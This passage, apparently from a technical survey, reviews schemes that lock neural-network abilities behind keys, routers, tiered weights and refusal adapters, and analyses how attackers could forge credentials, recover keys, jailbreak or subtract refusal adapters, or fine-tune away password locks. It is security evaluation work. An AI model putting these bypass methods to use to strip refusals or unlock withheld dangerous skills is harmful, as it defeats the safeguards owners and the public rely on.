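LymphNode uses a fixed key in place of a passport. Pei and colleagues designed it as an addition to a finished model, so the owner doesn't have to retrain anything. By default it adds noise to the features F(x), which a valid key cancels:

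F̃(x) = F(x) + M ⊙ Δ

Δ is a fixed noise pattern, and the mask M restricts it to chosen channels. The owner picks the channels that affect the loss most and adjusts the noise to cause as many errors as possible, using as few as 50 to 100 sample images.

The strength of the lock depends on how many channels the noise covers. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, noise in 60% of the channels cut accuracy from 94.5% to 13.6%. Noise in 20% of them cut it only to 88.6%, so an unauthorised user would lose little accuracy.

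The key consists of 32 bits, which the plug-in reads from 32 chosen values in the first layer's output. For each value y it calculates

b = ⌊|y| · 2⁶⌋ mod 2

This means multiplying the size of y by 64, dropping the fraction, and checking whether the result is odd (1) or even (0). If y is 0.400, then 64y is 25.6, which rounds down to 25 and gives a 1. If the key requires a 0 there, the user's software has to raise y to at least 0.40625, where 64y reaches 26. The software searches at random for small changes to the pixels that feed into y. Pei and colleagues generated 1,000 such credentials in under two seconds, and the changes are too small to see.

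Because the bit flips every 1/64, ordinary image compression can destroy a genuine credential. Pei and colleagues had to refine the pixel changes repeatedly so that credentials would survive compression. After JPEG compression at a quality setting of 80, 15.6% of credentials still worked with 10 rounds of refinement and 99.8% with 50.

The chance of a random match is (1/2)³², or about one in 4.3 billion, if the bits of an unauthorised image are independent and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

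An image that fails the check also gets the same disturbed output whether it has 31 correct bits or none, so an attacker can't improve a guess bit by bit the way MaungMaung and Kiya did with their scrambling keys.

### Guessing a key and forging a credential

The figure of 2⁻³² applies to an attacker who has never seen a valid credential. Pei and colleagues also tested an attacker who has intercepted 500 pairs, each containing the same image with and without the credential. In one method, the attacker averaged the differences within the pairs and added the average to a new image. In the other, the attacker trained a U-Net, a network that converts one image into another, to reproduce the authorised version.

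For comparison, Pei and colleagues trained two other models to work only when an image contains a trigger. The BadNets model needs a visible 3×3-pixel patch, and the Blended model needs a faint noise pattern across the whole image. The table shows how often each kind of forgery succeeded.

| Credential | Averaging | U-Net |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 100% | 100% |
| Blended pattern | 0% | 23.8% |
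| LymphNode key | 0% | 0% |

The BadNets result shows that low odds of guessing a credential don't make it hard to forge. A colour patch of that size contains 27 numbers, each with 256 possible values, so the chance of guessing it exactly is 2⁻²¹⁶, far below 2⁻³². (A network probably accepts near misses, which would improve the odds.) Both attacks still forged the patch every time, because an attacker who has seen it only has to copy it. Passports can also be forged without guessing. Random ones almost never work, but an attacker with the weights can calculate one that does.

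LymphNode resisted both attacks, but the attacks were weak. The usual formula for blending a pattern t into an image x is 0.9x + 0.1t. If a pixel goes from 0.50 to 0.54, the pattern's value there must be (0.54 − 0.45)/0.1 = 0.9. One pair of original and blended images would therefore reveal the whole pattern, apart from rounding errors, just as one pair cracked Chen and Wu's fixed version. The attacks achieved 0% and 23.8% against this simple credential, so their results can't establish much about a harder one.

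The U-Net was also poorly suited to attacking LymphNode. Pei and colleagues trained it to reproduce the exact pixels of the authorised image, although any pixels that give the right 32 bits would work. All 32 bits must be right at once, so a forger could make considerable progress and still score 0%. A forger who got each bit right 70% of the time would almost never succeed. At 90%, the forger would succeed with about 3% of images (0.9³²), which would be enough with unlimited queries.

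The design may also allow an attack that Pei and colleagues did not try. Each of the 32 values depends only on a small patch of pixels, and the key is the same for every image. An attacker could compare the intercepted pairs to see which patches the credential software changes, then copy those patches from one authorised image into a new image. The first layer should calculate the same 32 values from the same pixels, so the plug-in would find the key. The attack needs no guessing or training, but the pasted patches might make the new image harder to classify, and only an experiment could confirm that the attack works. A digital signature on the whole image would prevent it, because a signature for one image is invalid for any other.

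### What LymphNode's attacker cannot see

Pei and colleagues assume a trusted runtime that hides the key, features, memory and gradients. Their attacker knows the model's architecture and how the defence works, but can only send images and see the answers. Under these conditions, LymphNode limited a surrogate trained on the answers to 50,000 unauthorised queries to 15.28% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 85.24% without the defence. That result doesn't cover a licensee or anyone who can forge credentials.

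Pei and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who can change the model's parameters could find and bypass the plug-in. They fine-tuned the protected model on 10% of the training data and restored only 52.46% accuracy, which they considered a good result because a passport-protected model reached a similar 54.89% in the same test. But Chen and colleagues had already recovered more than 92% from passport-protected models with the same share of the data, so this kind of fine-tuning is a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do.

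An attacker who can only read the first layer's filters might still be able to crack the key. They could run 40 authorised images through that layer and look for values whose bit is the same for every image. The first layer of a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 produces 65,536 values per image. If the other bits behave like coin tosses, the chance that any of them also stays constant is about one in eight million. The 32 constant bits would therefore be the key, and their positions would show where to put it.

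The attacker may not need to open the device to read those filters. If the owner started from a public model and left its first layer unchanged, anyone can download them.

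## Training the gate and the model together

An attacker who can edit the program can remove an add-on such as LymphNode. Other designers have tried to prevent this by training the gate and the model together, so that the same weights do both jobs.

In *Automatically Lock Your Neural Networks When You're Away*, Ren, Wu and colleagues (2021) conclude that the authorisation check has to be in the weights of a single network whose architecture stays the same. They consider a simple design in which an owner trains one copy of a classifier on the right labels and another on wrong labels, and a third network switches to the good copy when it detects a mark on the image. A thief who has the weights can keep the good copy and discard the rest, just as a thief could delete the signature check from Cheng and colleagues' wrapper.

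Researchers locked image classifiers by changing the training data. They added a mark, such as a few bright pixels, to the bottom right corner of about half the images and kept those images' correct labels. They left the rest unmarked and gave them wrong labels. On CIFAR-10, one network trained on this mixture correctly classified 89.47% of marked images and 10.20% of unmarked ones, compared with 89.76% for an unlocked network.

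But sharing the weights does not always hide the right answer. One version was trained to label unmarked inputs as the next class, so a handwritten 3 became a 4. It got only 0.11% of unmarked digits right, but like Chen and Wu's first classifiers, it evidently still computed the right answer, which a thief could presumably recover by subtracting one from the output. Random labels avoid this problem, but a network trained that way still classified 49.36% of unmarked traffic signs correctly. The mark is also as easy to copy as the BadNets patch.

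### AuthNet

*AUTHNET* (Cai, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) ties a less obvious credential to particular channels inside the network. It divides an already trained image classifier into a head, made up of the early layers, and a tail, made up of the rest. The last layer of the head is the gate layer. These are all parts of the existing network, so a thief has no extra component to delete.

Cai and colleagues measure the average activation of each channel in the gate layer and choose the quietest ones, often about 5% of them, to carry the check. They then compute a key that alters every image x:

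x′ = mask × x + offset

They keep the head's weights fixed and adjust the mask and the offset until the altered images strongly activate the chosen channels and leave the others roughly as they were. Each chosen channel's activation should rise by a multiple of the largest average activation in the layer. If that average is 1.5 and the multiple is 2, the rise should be 3.

Finally, Cai and colleagues train the tail on altered images with correct labels and plain images with random labels. The tail learns to classify correctly only when the quiet channels are active. Across six networks, accuracy for authorised users fell by about one percentage point on average, while accuracy on plain images fell to between 14% and 35%. The tail needs several layers to learn both behaviours. When they put the gate layer near the end of one network, it still classified 77.93% of plain images correctly.

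The table shows some of their attacks on VGG13, a 13-layer network, trained on CIFAR-10.

| Input or attack | What the attacker needs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised use | – | 86.95 |
| Plain images | Stolen model | 23.03 |
| Averaging the differences within pairs | Stolen model, 100 pairs | 42.29 |
| Fine-tuning on a different dataset | Stolen model, other labelled images | 21.99–42.57 |
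| Fitting a new mask and offset | Stolen model, 10% of the training data | 70.93 |

Averaging is the wrong calculation for recovering this key because it treats the alteration as a fixed pattern and ignores the multiplication. Suppose a pixel goes from 0.20 to 0.18 in one image and from 0.80 to 0.42 in another. The mask is (0.42 − 0.18)/(0.80 − 0.20) = 0.4, and the offset is 0.18 − 0.08 = 0.10. Two pairs of original and altered images would crack the whole key, apart from rounding errors and pixels that have the same value in both originals. Cai and colleagues propose processing each authorised image with an extra noise function, which reduced the averaging attack to 28.90%. Fitting a line through many pairs might still reveal the key, but they report no such test.

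The last attack in the table needs no pairs. As in the attack on *Authority Backdoor*, the attacker uses the stolen model and labelled images to fit a new credential, here a mask and an offset. Cai and colleagues argue that getting within ten points of the original accuracy takes at least half the training data, which they consider too expensive for an attacker. But an attacker may not need to get that close. On ResNet-50, a larger network, 2% of the training data (1,000 images) was enough for 66.54% accuracy, compared with 74.54% for authorised users and 13.98% on plain images. The forged credential therefore recovered about 87% of the accuracy lost without a valid one.

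The removal tests are less informative. Fine-tuning on one dataset and measuring accuracy on another is an unrealistic attack, since a thief would normally train on the task they care about. In a more realistic test, Cai and colleagues added one new layer after the locked network and trained only that layer on 20% of CIFAR-10. Accuracy reached just 12.01% on AlexNet and 15.95% on ResNet-18. But the new layer receives only the network's final scores, which the owner has trained the network to make nearly random for plain images.

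Cai and colleagues never retrain the head, so it still extracts the same features as the original classifier. A thief would do better to keep the head and train a new tail on labelled images, which does not require finding the chosen channels. Ren and colleagues' argument therefore applies to part of AuthNet too, because the check shares its weights with the tail but leaves the head working.

Cai and colleagues considered an attacker who inserts a corrective layer before the gate, and in response spread 150 authentication channels over three layers. The attack then reached 29.4% accuracy with 10% of the training data, 40.2% with 20% and 72.06% with half. However, this version classified 39.09% of plain images correctly before any attack, so the attack with 10% of the data made the stolen model less accurate. This suggests that the attack was badly trained, so the result is weak evidence of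 the lock's strength.

### A key that rearranges the weights

AuthNet's key still enters through the image, where an attacker with the weights can search for a substitute. El Feghali and colleagues instead put the key into the arrangement of the weights, in what they call a Tiered Language Model. They also wanted to avoid passwords in the prompt, because fine-tuning can remove the need for them.

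An earlier form of the idea appeared in image classification. *On Hiding Neural Networks Inside Neural Networks* (Guo, Wu and Weinberger, 2020) showed how an industrial spy could smuggle a secret model out of a company inside an ordinary-looking one. A key shuffles the weights within each layer to produce the secret network. Training adds the loss of the unshuffled network on a public task to the loss of the shuffled network on a secret task, and adjusts the shared weights to reduce the total. A single ResNet-50 trained this way reached 94.33% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 75.15% on CIFAR-100, almost the same as two separate networks.

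El Feghali and colleagues use a key that moves larger pieces of the model. Each layer of their language models contains attention heads, which collect information from earlier in the text, and a block of neurons that processes it. The key swaps whole heads and whole neurons between layers, and each neuron moves with its incoming and outgoing weights. In the model with 180 million parameters (180M), the key consists of 2 head swaps and 878 neuron swaps. Applying the key a second time restores the public model.

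θ denotes all the weights as the owner publishes them, and C_K(θ) denotes the same weights after the swaps. S is the roughly 5% of weights that the key moves, which El Feghali and colleagues call the tier parameters.

The model has to work with both arrangements of its weights, so the owner can't just choose a key for a finished model. When El Feghali and colleagues used random swaps to move 5% of the weights in Qwen-3-8B, a public language model, its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, fell from 74.7% to 50.8%. Li and colleagues' hardware scheme can scramble a finished model because the scrambled version is supposed to fail.

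### Two models in one set of weights

Training has two stages. During pretraining, both arrangements learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in the same public English text. The text passes through the public model and the keyed model, and each pass gives a cross-entropy loss ℓ and its gradient ∇ℓ. The two groups of weights use different gradients:

tier parameters S:  ∇ℓ(C_K(θ))

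all other weights:  0.5 ∇ℓ(θ) + 0.5 ∇ℓ(C_K(θ))

The tier parameters therefore change only to improve the keyed model, while the other weights change to improve both. Suppose the key swaps neuron A in layer 3 with neuron B in layer 9. Training adjusts A only for its role in layer 9 of the keyed model. In the public model, A stays in layer 3 and still affects the output, but training can adjust only the surrounding weights to suit it there. The public model comes to depend less on the tier parameters, which makes it safer for the owner to change them later.

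In the second stage, the owner freezes the other weights and trains S on private data through the keyed model. The public model contains S too, so these changes could still disturb it. El Feghali and colleagues add a penalty to limit this:

L = ℓ_private(C_K(θ)) + β · KL(p_before ‖ p_now)

Here p_before and p_now are the probabilities that the public model gives to each possible next token before this stage and now. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far they differ:

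KL = Σ p_before · log(p_before / p_now)

Suppose the public model originally gave two possible words probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and now gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The divergence is 0.8 × 0.288 − 0.2 × 0.693, or about 0.09. It would be zero if the probabilities had not changed. El Feghali and colleagues set β to 0.1, so this example would add about 0.009 to the loss. A larger β keeps the public model closer to its original probabilities but leaves the keyed model less room to learn.

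### Results and cost

El Feghali and colleagues tested three private abilities, which stood in for dangerous ones that their small models could not acquire. They trained a 650M model on four billion tokens of Spanish. The keyed model steadily improved at Spanish while the public model did not, and both kept their English.

They also taught the 650M model to follow instructions. Another language model judged its answers against reference answers, and the keyed model's win rate rose from about 50% to over 85% within 500 training steps. The public model's rate fell to about 15%.

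For the third ability, they invented 400 people, gave each an age, profession, hobby and salary, and trained the 180M model on the resulting biographies. The keyed model recalled all of them perfectly, and the public model recalled none.

Two passes per training step roughly double the computation needed for pretraining. In separate runs at 180M, El Feghali and colleagues made the keyed pass only once every 20 steps, which cut the extra computation to about 5%. The resulting keyed model was almost as good as one trained with a keyed pass at every step, and the difference nearly disappeared after private fine-tuning. The public model also needed about 6% more training steps than an ordinary model to reach the same loss.

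In the most compact encoding, the key would take up 5.85 KiB for the 180M model and 12.71 KiB for the 650M one, compared with 3 MiB and 11 MiB for low-rank adapters of similar ability. The key files actually used are larger. The key's small size makes it easy to send to customers, but also easy for them to leak.

An owner can also build several levels of access. In one 180M-parameter model, three keys moved separate groups of weights and unlocked German, Turkish and Spanish in turn. Holders of a higher key also kept the abilities that the lower keys unlocked. The public model's loss on English changed by less than 0.005 throughout.

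### Searching for the key

El Feghali and colleagues tried three attacks on the model that had memorised the biographies. One assumes that part of the key has leaked. They applied random subsets of the correct swaps, 100 for each subset size, and measured how many biographies the model recalled. Recall stayed near zero until the attacker had more than 90% of the key, then rose steeply. They compare this to the behaviour of a cryptographic secret.

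The number of possible keys is certainly large. With N heads or neurons and k swaps, it is

N! / ((N − 2k)! · 2ᵏ · k!)

Four neurons and one swap give 24/(2 × 2 × 1) = 6 possible keys. The 180M model has roughly 2 to the power of 48,000, so guessing complete keys is infeasible. But an attacker may be able to improve a key one swap at a time, as MaungMaung and Kiya's attack on their own scrambling locks showed.

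The loss on ordinary English might guide such a search better than recall of the biographies, which stays near zero for so long. Joint pretraining made the correct arrangement good at English, so an attacker could try a swap, measure the loss on public text, and keep the swap if the loss fell. This would require no private data. It is unclear whether it would work, since a single correct swap might change the loss too little to notice, or raise it until other swaps were in place. El Feghali and colleagues did not report how partial keys affect the loss on English.

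An attacker can also look for the tier parameters by their size. After private fine-tuning, the neurons that the key moves tend to have smaller weights than the others. El Feghali and colleagues ranked the heads and neurons by size and selected as many as the key contains, assuming that the attacker knows that number. The F1 score was about 54%, which in this case equals the share of picks that were correct. Random picks would be correct roughly 5% of the time.

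This would shorten a search for the pairs of neurons that the key swaps, although it does not reveal the pairs themselves. The 878 swaps involve 1,756 neurons, so an attacker who had identified all of them would have about 1.5 million possible pairs to test. That is feasible if each pair can be tested separately. The pretraining rule may also help the attacker, because a tier neuron trains only in the layer to which the key sends it. Its weights may therefore fit that layer better than the one where the public file stores it, but this would need to be tested.

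The difference in size may be partly avoidable. El Feghali and colleagues used a small extra penalty on the tier parameters in the two-level models, which may have shrunk those parameters. The three-key model had no such penalty, and the same test on its neurons scored only 33%. That model differed in other ways too, so the penalty may not be the cause.

### Facts and skills

In the remaining attack, the attacker has half the biographies but no key, and fine-tunes all the weights of the public model on that half. El Feghali and colleagues compared three starting points: an ordinary model, a tiered model that had never seen the biographies, and the tiered model whose keyed arrangement had memorised all of them. All three soon learned the half they were given, but none recalled anything from the other half, even after 100 passes through the data.

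The reasoning behind this test comes from research on unlearning, which tries to make a trained model forget something. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, asked whether unlearning removes facts or only hides them. They retrained models on some of the "forgotten" facts and tested them on others that nobody could infer from the first group. Any improvement on the second group must come from information still in the weights. For facts learned in pretraining, retraining recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy.

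The tiered model did much better, but its weights still contain the biographies, since the key recovers every one. This attack did not find them. Deeb and Roger warn that retraining can miss information if a model stores each fact in a separate place. They also found that testing on facts taught by fine-tuning can make an unlearning method look stronger than it is. When they used random birthdays taught this way, two of their three unlearning methods held recovery below 35%. El Feghali and colleagues' biographies are facts of the same kind.

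Even so, the tiered model should resist this attack better than an unlearned one. An unlearned model once had the knowledge in working form, and further training can undo the change that suppressed it. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) reports that even fine-tuning on unrelated material can do this, mostly by moving the weights back along the path the erasure took. The public arrangement of a tiered model could never produce the biographies, so there is no such path to retrace. Fine-tuning also changes weight values gradually, whereas the key moves weights between layers.

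Training on part of a skill improves the rest, so a model that reads half a collection of Spanish text gets better at the other half, whereas learning one invented person's salary doesn't help an attacker work out another's. An attacker can therefore train the public model in a skill without recovering anything the owner hid. In the instruction-following experiment, El Feghali and colleagues' training took 500 steps, or about 16 million tokens, to raise the win rate above 85%. At the speed they report, that is roughly ten minutes on eight high-end processors. The training data is public, so an attacker could probably teach the public model just as quickly. El Feghali and colleagues did not try the fine-tuning attack on this skill or on Spanish.

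Good training data may be much harder to get for a skill such as advanced virology. In that case, the attacker's main obstacle is the shortage of data, and the key protects the skill only to the extent that the owner can keep similar data from the attacker.

Testing a lock on a skill is also harder than testing one on facts. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) points out that fine-tuning can teach a model the material the evaluator is testing for. Improvement after fine-tuning therefore doesn't prove that the lock leaked. The evaluator needs to check whether the locked model learns the skill faster than a model that never had it.

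*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison of this kind on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. The method gives each subject a small module in every layer, beside a larger core. Text on virology always trains the virology module, but in the main experiment it trained the core only about half the time. Much of what the model learns about virology therefore ends up in the module, which the owner can delete before publishing the rest.

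To test whether the skill was really gone, Roland and colleagues fine-tuned the remaining model on about half a million tokens from the deleted subject. It resisted relearning about as well as a model trained without any text labelled as belonging to that subject, and much better than a model that had unlearning applied after training. The pattern held in models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, although they trained the largest ones only once. They expect an attacker with much more data or computing power to recover some of the skill even from a model never trained on the subject.

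This method leaves the skill out of the published model, whereas a tiered model includes it in locked form. A thief who has only the published core therefore has nothing to unlock and must train the core on the subject again. But to give a customer the skill, the owner would have to send the module itself. In an 800M model each module had 49.2 million parameters, or nearly 100 megabytes at two bytes per parameter, compared with a few kilobytes for a tiered model's key.

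El Feghali and colleagues acknowledge that their models are far smaller than the leading ones and that larger models may leak in new ways. They tried only three attacks and name several others that a well-resourced attacker might use, including a structured search for the permutation and an analysis of the model's activations. They also offer no cryptographic proof that finding the key is hard.

Guo and colleagues proved a related result for their hidden image classifiers. Deciding whether some shuffle of a network's weights gives a low enough error on a secret task is NP-complete, which means no known method solves every case efficiently. However, this result is only about the hardest cases. A network trained to work under one particular key may be much easier to attack, especially if the training has left traces such as smaller weights.

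El Feghali and colleagues' research group has released a series of tiered models, ranging from about 20 million to 650 million parameters. One of them, McGill-NLP's *TLM-70M*, comes with its key, so anyone who tries to work out the swaps from the weights alone can check how many they got right.

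## Adapters and routers as gates in language models

El Feghali and colleagues had to pretrain their tiered models with the key in place, which few organisations can afford to do. It is much cheaper to download a finished language model, fine-tune it on private text, and attach a gate afterwards. The gate usually consists of adapters (the small add-on weight files described earlier) and a mechanism that selects among them for each request. The base model stays frozen and works just as well without the gate, so the protection depends mainly on who can obtain the adapters.

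The simplest adapter scheme needs no learned gate. *SEQR* (2025) describes an earlier system, AdapterSwap, which divides an organisation's data among several adapters and applies only those the user is authorised to use. Later designers have trained a router to choose the adapters, or have instead used adapters to remove abilities.

### From a token to an adapter

Shaaban and Elmahallawy's *SecureGate*, from February 2026, is for organisations that want to fine-tune a model together without showing each other their documents, an approach called federated learning. Each organisation trains a revealing adapter on its raw text, including names and addresses, and a secure adapter on a copy in which software has replaced those details with a placeholder. It sends only the secure adapter to the central server, which averages the organisations' versions and returns the result. It keeps the revealing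 adapter, the router and the keys.

Suppose a lawyer at one of these organisations asks about a court case. The request begins with a 20-character key, which the organisation's private tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens) turns into a single token. The public tokenizer has no entry for the key. The frozen base model first processes the whole request with no adapter attached. The router, a small neural network, then receives the final layer's activations at the key's position, gives each adapter a probability and selects the most probable one. The software removes the key and runs the question through the model again with the selected adapter attached. The extra pass added about 13% to the running time in one test. If the key is wrong or missing, the lawyer gets an answer from the secure adapter.

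In the tests, the router selected the right adapter every time, with and without valid tokens. The researchers also used two attacks to measure how much private data leaked. In an extraction attack, the attacker generates a large amount of text and collects the personal details in it. Recall is the share of the training data's personal details that the attacker recovers. In a ranking attack, the attacker takes a sentence with one detail missing and picks the candidate, out of 50, that the model rates most likely, so random guessing would succeed 2% of the time. The table gives averages over ten organisations, each with its own share of a set of European Court of Human Rights cases.

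| Base model | Recall, valid token | Recall, no valid token | Ranking, valid token | Ranking, no valid token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-1.7B | 16.01% | 3.91% | 22.10% | 3.67% |
| Gemma 2-2B | 0.03% | 0.00% | 69.67% | 4.88% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 12.78% | 0.40% | 43.90% | 5.71% |

The largest drop in recall that *SecureGate* highlights is 17-fold, from 16.56% to 0.97%, for one organisation using the Llama model. Testing with only one attack can miss memorised data. Gemma's recall was almost zero even with a valid token, but the ranking attack picked the right detail about 70% of the time.

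Without a token, the router selected the secure adapter every time, so the slight leakage that remained came from the adapter itself. The surrounding text can reveal a detail that the software has masked. In a test on Yelp reviews, an attacker without a token still identified the right location 24% of the time. Even perfect routing therefore protects private details only as well as the secure adapter does.

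### Trying to fool the router

In October 2026, Shaaban and Elmahallawy described LOCKET, a similar system for a single organisation, and tested its router much more thoroughly. They point out that these language models process text from left to right, so the activations at any position depend only on the tokens up to that point. The key comes directly after the marker that opens the text, so nothing the user writes after the key can change the router's input. A jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round a model's restrictions) might therefore affect an adapter's output, but it can't switch adapters.

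They confirmed this with 3,922 prompts, which included jailbreaks, text in other languages, keys missing the last character, and keys with one letter replaced by an identical-looking Cyrillic one. The router sent every prompt to the intended adapter. It also rejected the 80 prompts in which the genuine key appeared somewhere other than the start.

Shaaban and Elmahallawy then put each of the 128,259 tokens in the vocabulary where the key belongs, and only the key selected the revealing adapter. They had already trained the router on near misses from earlier sweeps, which would weaken most tests but matters less here, because the sweep covered every single token an attacker could try. An attacker who had the router's weights could search for artificial activations that correspond to no token, much as Yang and colleagues searched for a pattern that unlocked their classifier. Shaaban and Elmahallawy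 leave for future work adaptive searches of the router's input and attempts to recover the key from the model's behaviour.

The extraction results resembled those of the earlier system. On court cases, recall fell from 8.38% with the key to 0.19% without it for Llama 3.2-3B, and from 5.92% to 1.09% for the larger Qwen3-8B. More queries mainly helped attackers who had the key. On a smaller Llama model, an attacker with the key recovered 3 genuine details from 500 generated texts and 46 from 15,000, while an attacker without it recovered none from 500 and 3 from 15,000.

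An organisation can also train several revealing adapters, each with its own key. In one test, the ranking attack on the court cases was 29.41% accurate with the key for those cases and only 7.69% accurate with the key for Yelp reviews.

What an unauthorised user can learn depends on how the organisation trains the adapter used without the key. Shaaban and Elmahallawy tested how well an attacker could tell whether a document was in the training data, using a score on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The attacker scored 0.689 with the key. Without it, the attacker scored 0.628 against an adapter trained on masked text and 0.503 against one trained with differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit any one document's influence. Masking hid most of the names but did little to hide which documents the organisation had used.

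A stolen key works until the organisation replaces it. Replacing it requires retraining only the small router, whereas Chen's keyed image classifier needed retraining for every new key.

### Locking features with refusals

*LOCKET* (He, Duddu and Asokan, 2025) proposes the opposite design, in which the base model has all the features and each adapter makes it refuse one of them. A chatbot company could then sell features such as mathematics or database queries separately.

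When a customer logs in, the company's account system looks up which features they have paid for and attaches the refusal adapters for all the others. A customer who has paid only for mathematics gets a model with refusal adapters for database queries, summarisation and general knowledge. If they ask for a database query, the model replies that they are not authorised. Customers don't put a key in the prompt, so they have no key to share, although they could still share their accounts.

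To train an adapter, He and colleagues pair each question about the locked feature with a refusal and a correct answer. At each step they find a small change to the model's activations that makes the correct answer more likely, then adjust the adapter so that the model refuses despite the change. This training is meant to make the model resist jailbreaks too. A second term in the loss, a Kullback–Leibler divergence like the one in the tiered models, keeps answers to unrelated questions close to the original ones.

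Combining several adapters caused a problem. When the researchers simply added them together, the model refused everything, sometimes by repeating "sorry". They therefore limit the combined adapter in each layer. If ΔW is the sum of the adapters ΔWᵢ, and ‖ΔW‖ is the most that it can stretch any input, the limit is

c = τ · max ‖ΔWᵢ‖

and a sum that exceeds the limit is multiplied by c/‖ΔW‖. Suppose two adapters have strengths of 2.0 and 1.5, their sum has a strength of 3.2, and τ is 0.8. The limit is 1.6, so the company halves every number in the sum.

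In the main tests, with up to four features, the model scored zero on every locked feature and lost at most 7% of its performance on the others. The lock was less complete with more features. In one test with six locked, the model still answered 12% of history questions correctly, compared with 54% when unlocked.

He and colleagues attacked the locks with several automated methods for writing jailbreaks. The jailbreaks got past the refusal adapters at most 5% of the time, compared with up to 97% for a model they had fine-tuned to require a password. However, they counted an attack as successful whenever the reply contained no refusal words such as "sorry" or "unable". This test counts useless replies as successes and right answers that follow an apology as failures, so the true rate could be higher or lower.

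The strongest attacker considered has a local copy of the locked model and uses it to refine prompts for the company's server. This is a demanding test of the refusals, but an attacker with such a copy might not need a jailbreak, because they could try to remove the adapter.

### Authorisation outside the prompt

In *Policy-Masked Private Experts*, Huang and Singh (2026) describe a gate that does not depend on what the user writes. They start from mixture-of-experts models, in which some layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to the few with the highest scores. They added 16 private experts to each of two layers in Qwen3-30B-A3B, a public model of this kind, and trained only the new experts and their router, using examples of outside software tool use.

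A trusted policy system supplies a true or false value for each request, indicating whether it is authorised. A missing or malformed value counts as false, and text in the prompt can't change it. Before each of the two layers selects its experts, the software sets the scores of the forbidden ones to minus infinity. These are the private experts for an unauthorised request and the public experts for an authorised one. Suppose a layer uses one expert, and its two public experts score 2.1 and 1.4 while its two private experts score 3.0 and 0.5. An unauthorised request runs the public expert that scored 2.1, and an authorised request runs the private expert that scored 3.0.

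Huang and Singh separate three guarantees that are easy to confuse. The main one is that an unauthorised request never runs a private expert. They tested this in 64 scenarios, including some where users claimed to be administrators or the software processed authorised and unauthorised requests together. None of the 96 denied requests ran a private expert. In a separate check, counters attached directly to the private experts recorded 11,616 inputs, the same number as the routing logs.

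The second guarantee is that training changes only the private part of the model. A digital fingerprint of the public weights was identical before and after training in all three runs.

The third guarantee, that the private experts improve the model at a stated task, held only on some tests. On 75 tasks that required tools, authorised users got 72.0% right, compared with 50.7% for the public model. On a set of 160 more complicated tasks, the figures were 14.4% and 15.0%. An operator can therefore control access to a module perfectly and still find that it adds nothing for some uses.

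The 50.7% also shows how much an unauthorised user can do without the private experts. Huang and Singh warn operators not to present a denial as proof that the user can't get the ability some other way. The public weights may already contain that ability, and the gate controls only what the new training added.

They also put an ordinary adapter of the same size behind an on-off switch. The adapter was about as useful as the private experts on the 75 tasks, but during denied requests the counters recorded 1,225 calls to parts of it that should have been off. That was only about 0.04% of the calls recorded during authorised requests, and it may reflect a fault in this implementation. Still, the 100% routing accuracy of the two token-based systems measures only which adapter the router selected. Counters like these would show whether any other adapter ran.

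### When the attacker gets the files

All four systems assume that the weights stay on computers the attacker does not control. The table shows what could happen if that assumption failed.

| System | Who holds the weights | What a thief could do | Tested or inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SecureGate* | Each organisation holds its revealing adapter and router; the server and other organisations see only secure adapters | Load the revealing adapter without the router | The researchers ran the adapter alone, but not as an attack |
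| Token router of Shaaban and Elmahallawy | The organisation | Load the revealing adapter without the router | Inferred |
| Refusal adapters of He and colleagues | The chatbot company | Leave the refusal adapter off, or subtract it | The researchers timed detaching it; the theft and subtraction are inferred |
| Private experts of Huang and Singh | The operator | Set the authorisation value to true | The researchers tested authorised use; the theft is inferred |

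The evidence is strongest for *SecureGate*, which ran the revealing adapter by itself to check that the router did not reduce quality. The adapter's perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, was 6.46 alone and 6.32 with the router and a valid token. The secure adapter alone scored 16.03. The revealing adapter therefore needs neither the router nor the token. The October system uses the same kind of adapter, so stealing the adapter and running it alone should work there too. For the smallest Llama model, a thief would need to steal only about 23 megabytes, because the base model is public.

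A refusal adapter is even easier to defeat if the company stores it separately, since the thief can run the base model without it. Detaching an adapter takes 0.02 seconds, according to He and colleagues. The base models in their experiments are public, so nobody would need to steal them. The adapter would matter only if the company had a valuable private base model.

The thief might instead get a single file in which the company has added the adapter to the weights. If a weight was originally 0.80 and the adapter changed it by −0.35, the file contains 0.45. A thief who also has the adapter can account for any scaling the company applied, subtract −0.35 and recover 0.80, apart from rounding errors.

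Without the adapter file, the thief could train their own refusal adapter and subtract that. Nobody in these papers tried this, but research on other models makes it plausible. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) reports that subtracting the weight changes an image model learned for one task can sharply reduce its accuracy on that task while largely preserving other abilities. However, a refusal may not behave like an image task, and the thief's adapter might differ too much from the company's. Some owners use adapters to mark each licensee's copy, and a thief could try to subtract those too. Fine-tuning is a better-established attack and has already unlocked password-locked language models. He and colleagues rely on customers never getting the weights.

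For the private experts, the thief would need the private weights as well as the public model. With both, they could change the authorisation value, or the few lines of code that apply the mask, so that the model treats every request as authorised. Huang and Singh explicitly exclude an attacker who can modify the weights, the software or the computer that runs it.

### Withholding a module or training a refusal

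If a developer publishes the base model without the revealing adapter or the private experts, a thief has nothing to unlock. The same is true when Roland and colleagues delete modules before release. A refusal adapter does not give this protection because, as they point out, refusal training restricts what a model writes but leaves the underlying ability intact.

*Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile* (2026) reports a pattern in a robot-control model that earlier unlearning studies found in language models. After researchers suppressed a skill by subtracting the weight changes associated with it, the model relearned the skill much faster than a model that had never learned it. This edit differs from a refusal adapter, but both leave the skill in the weights.

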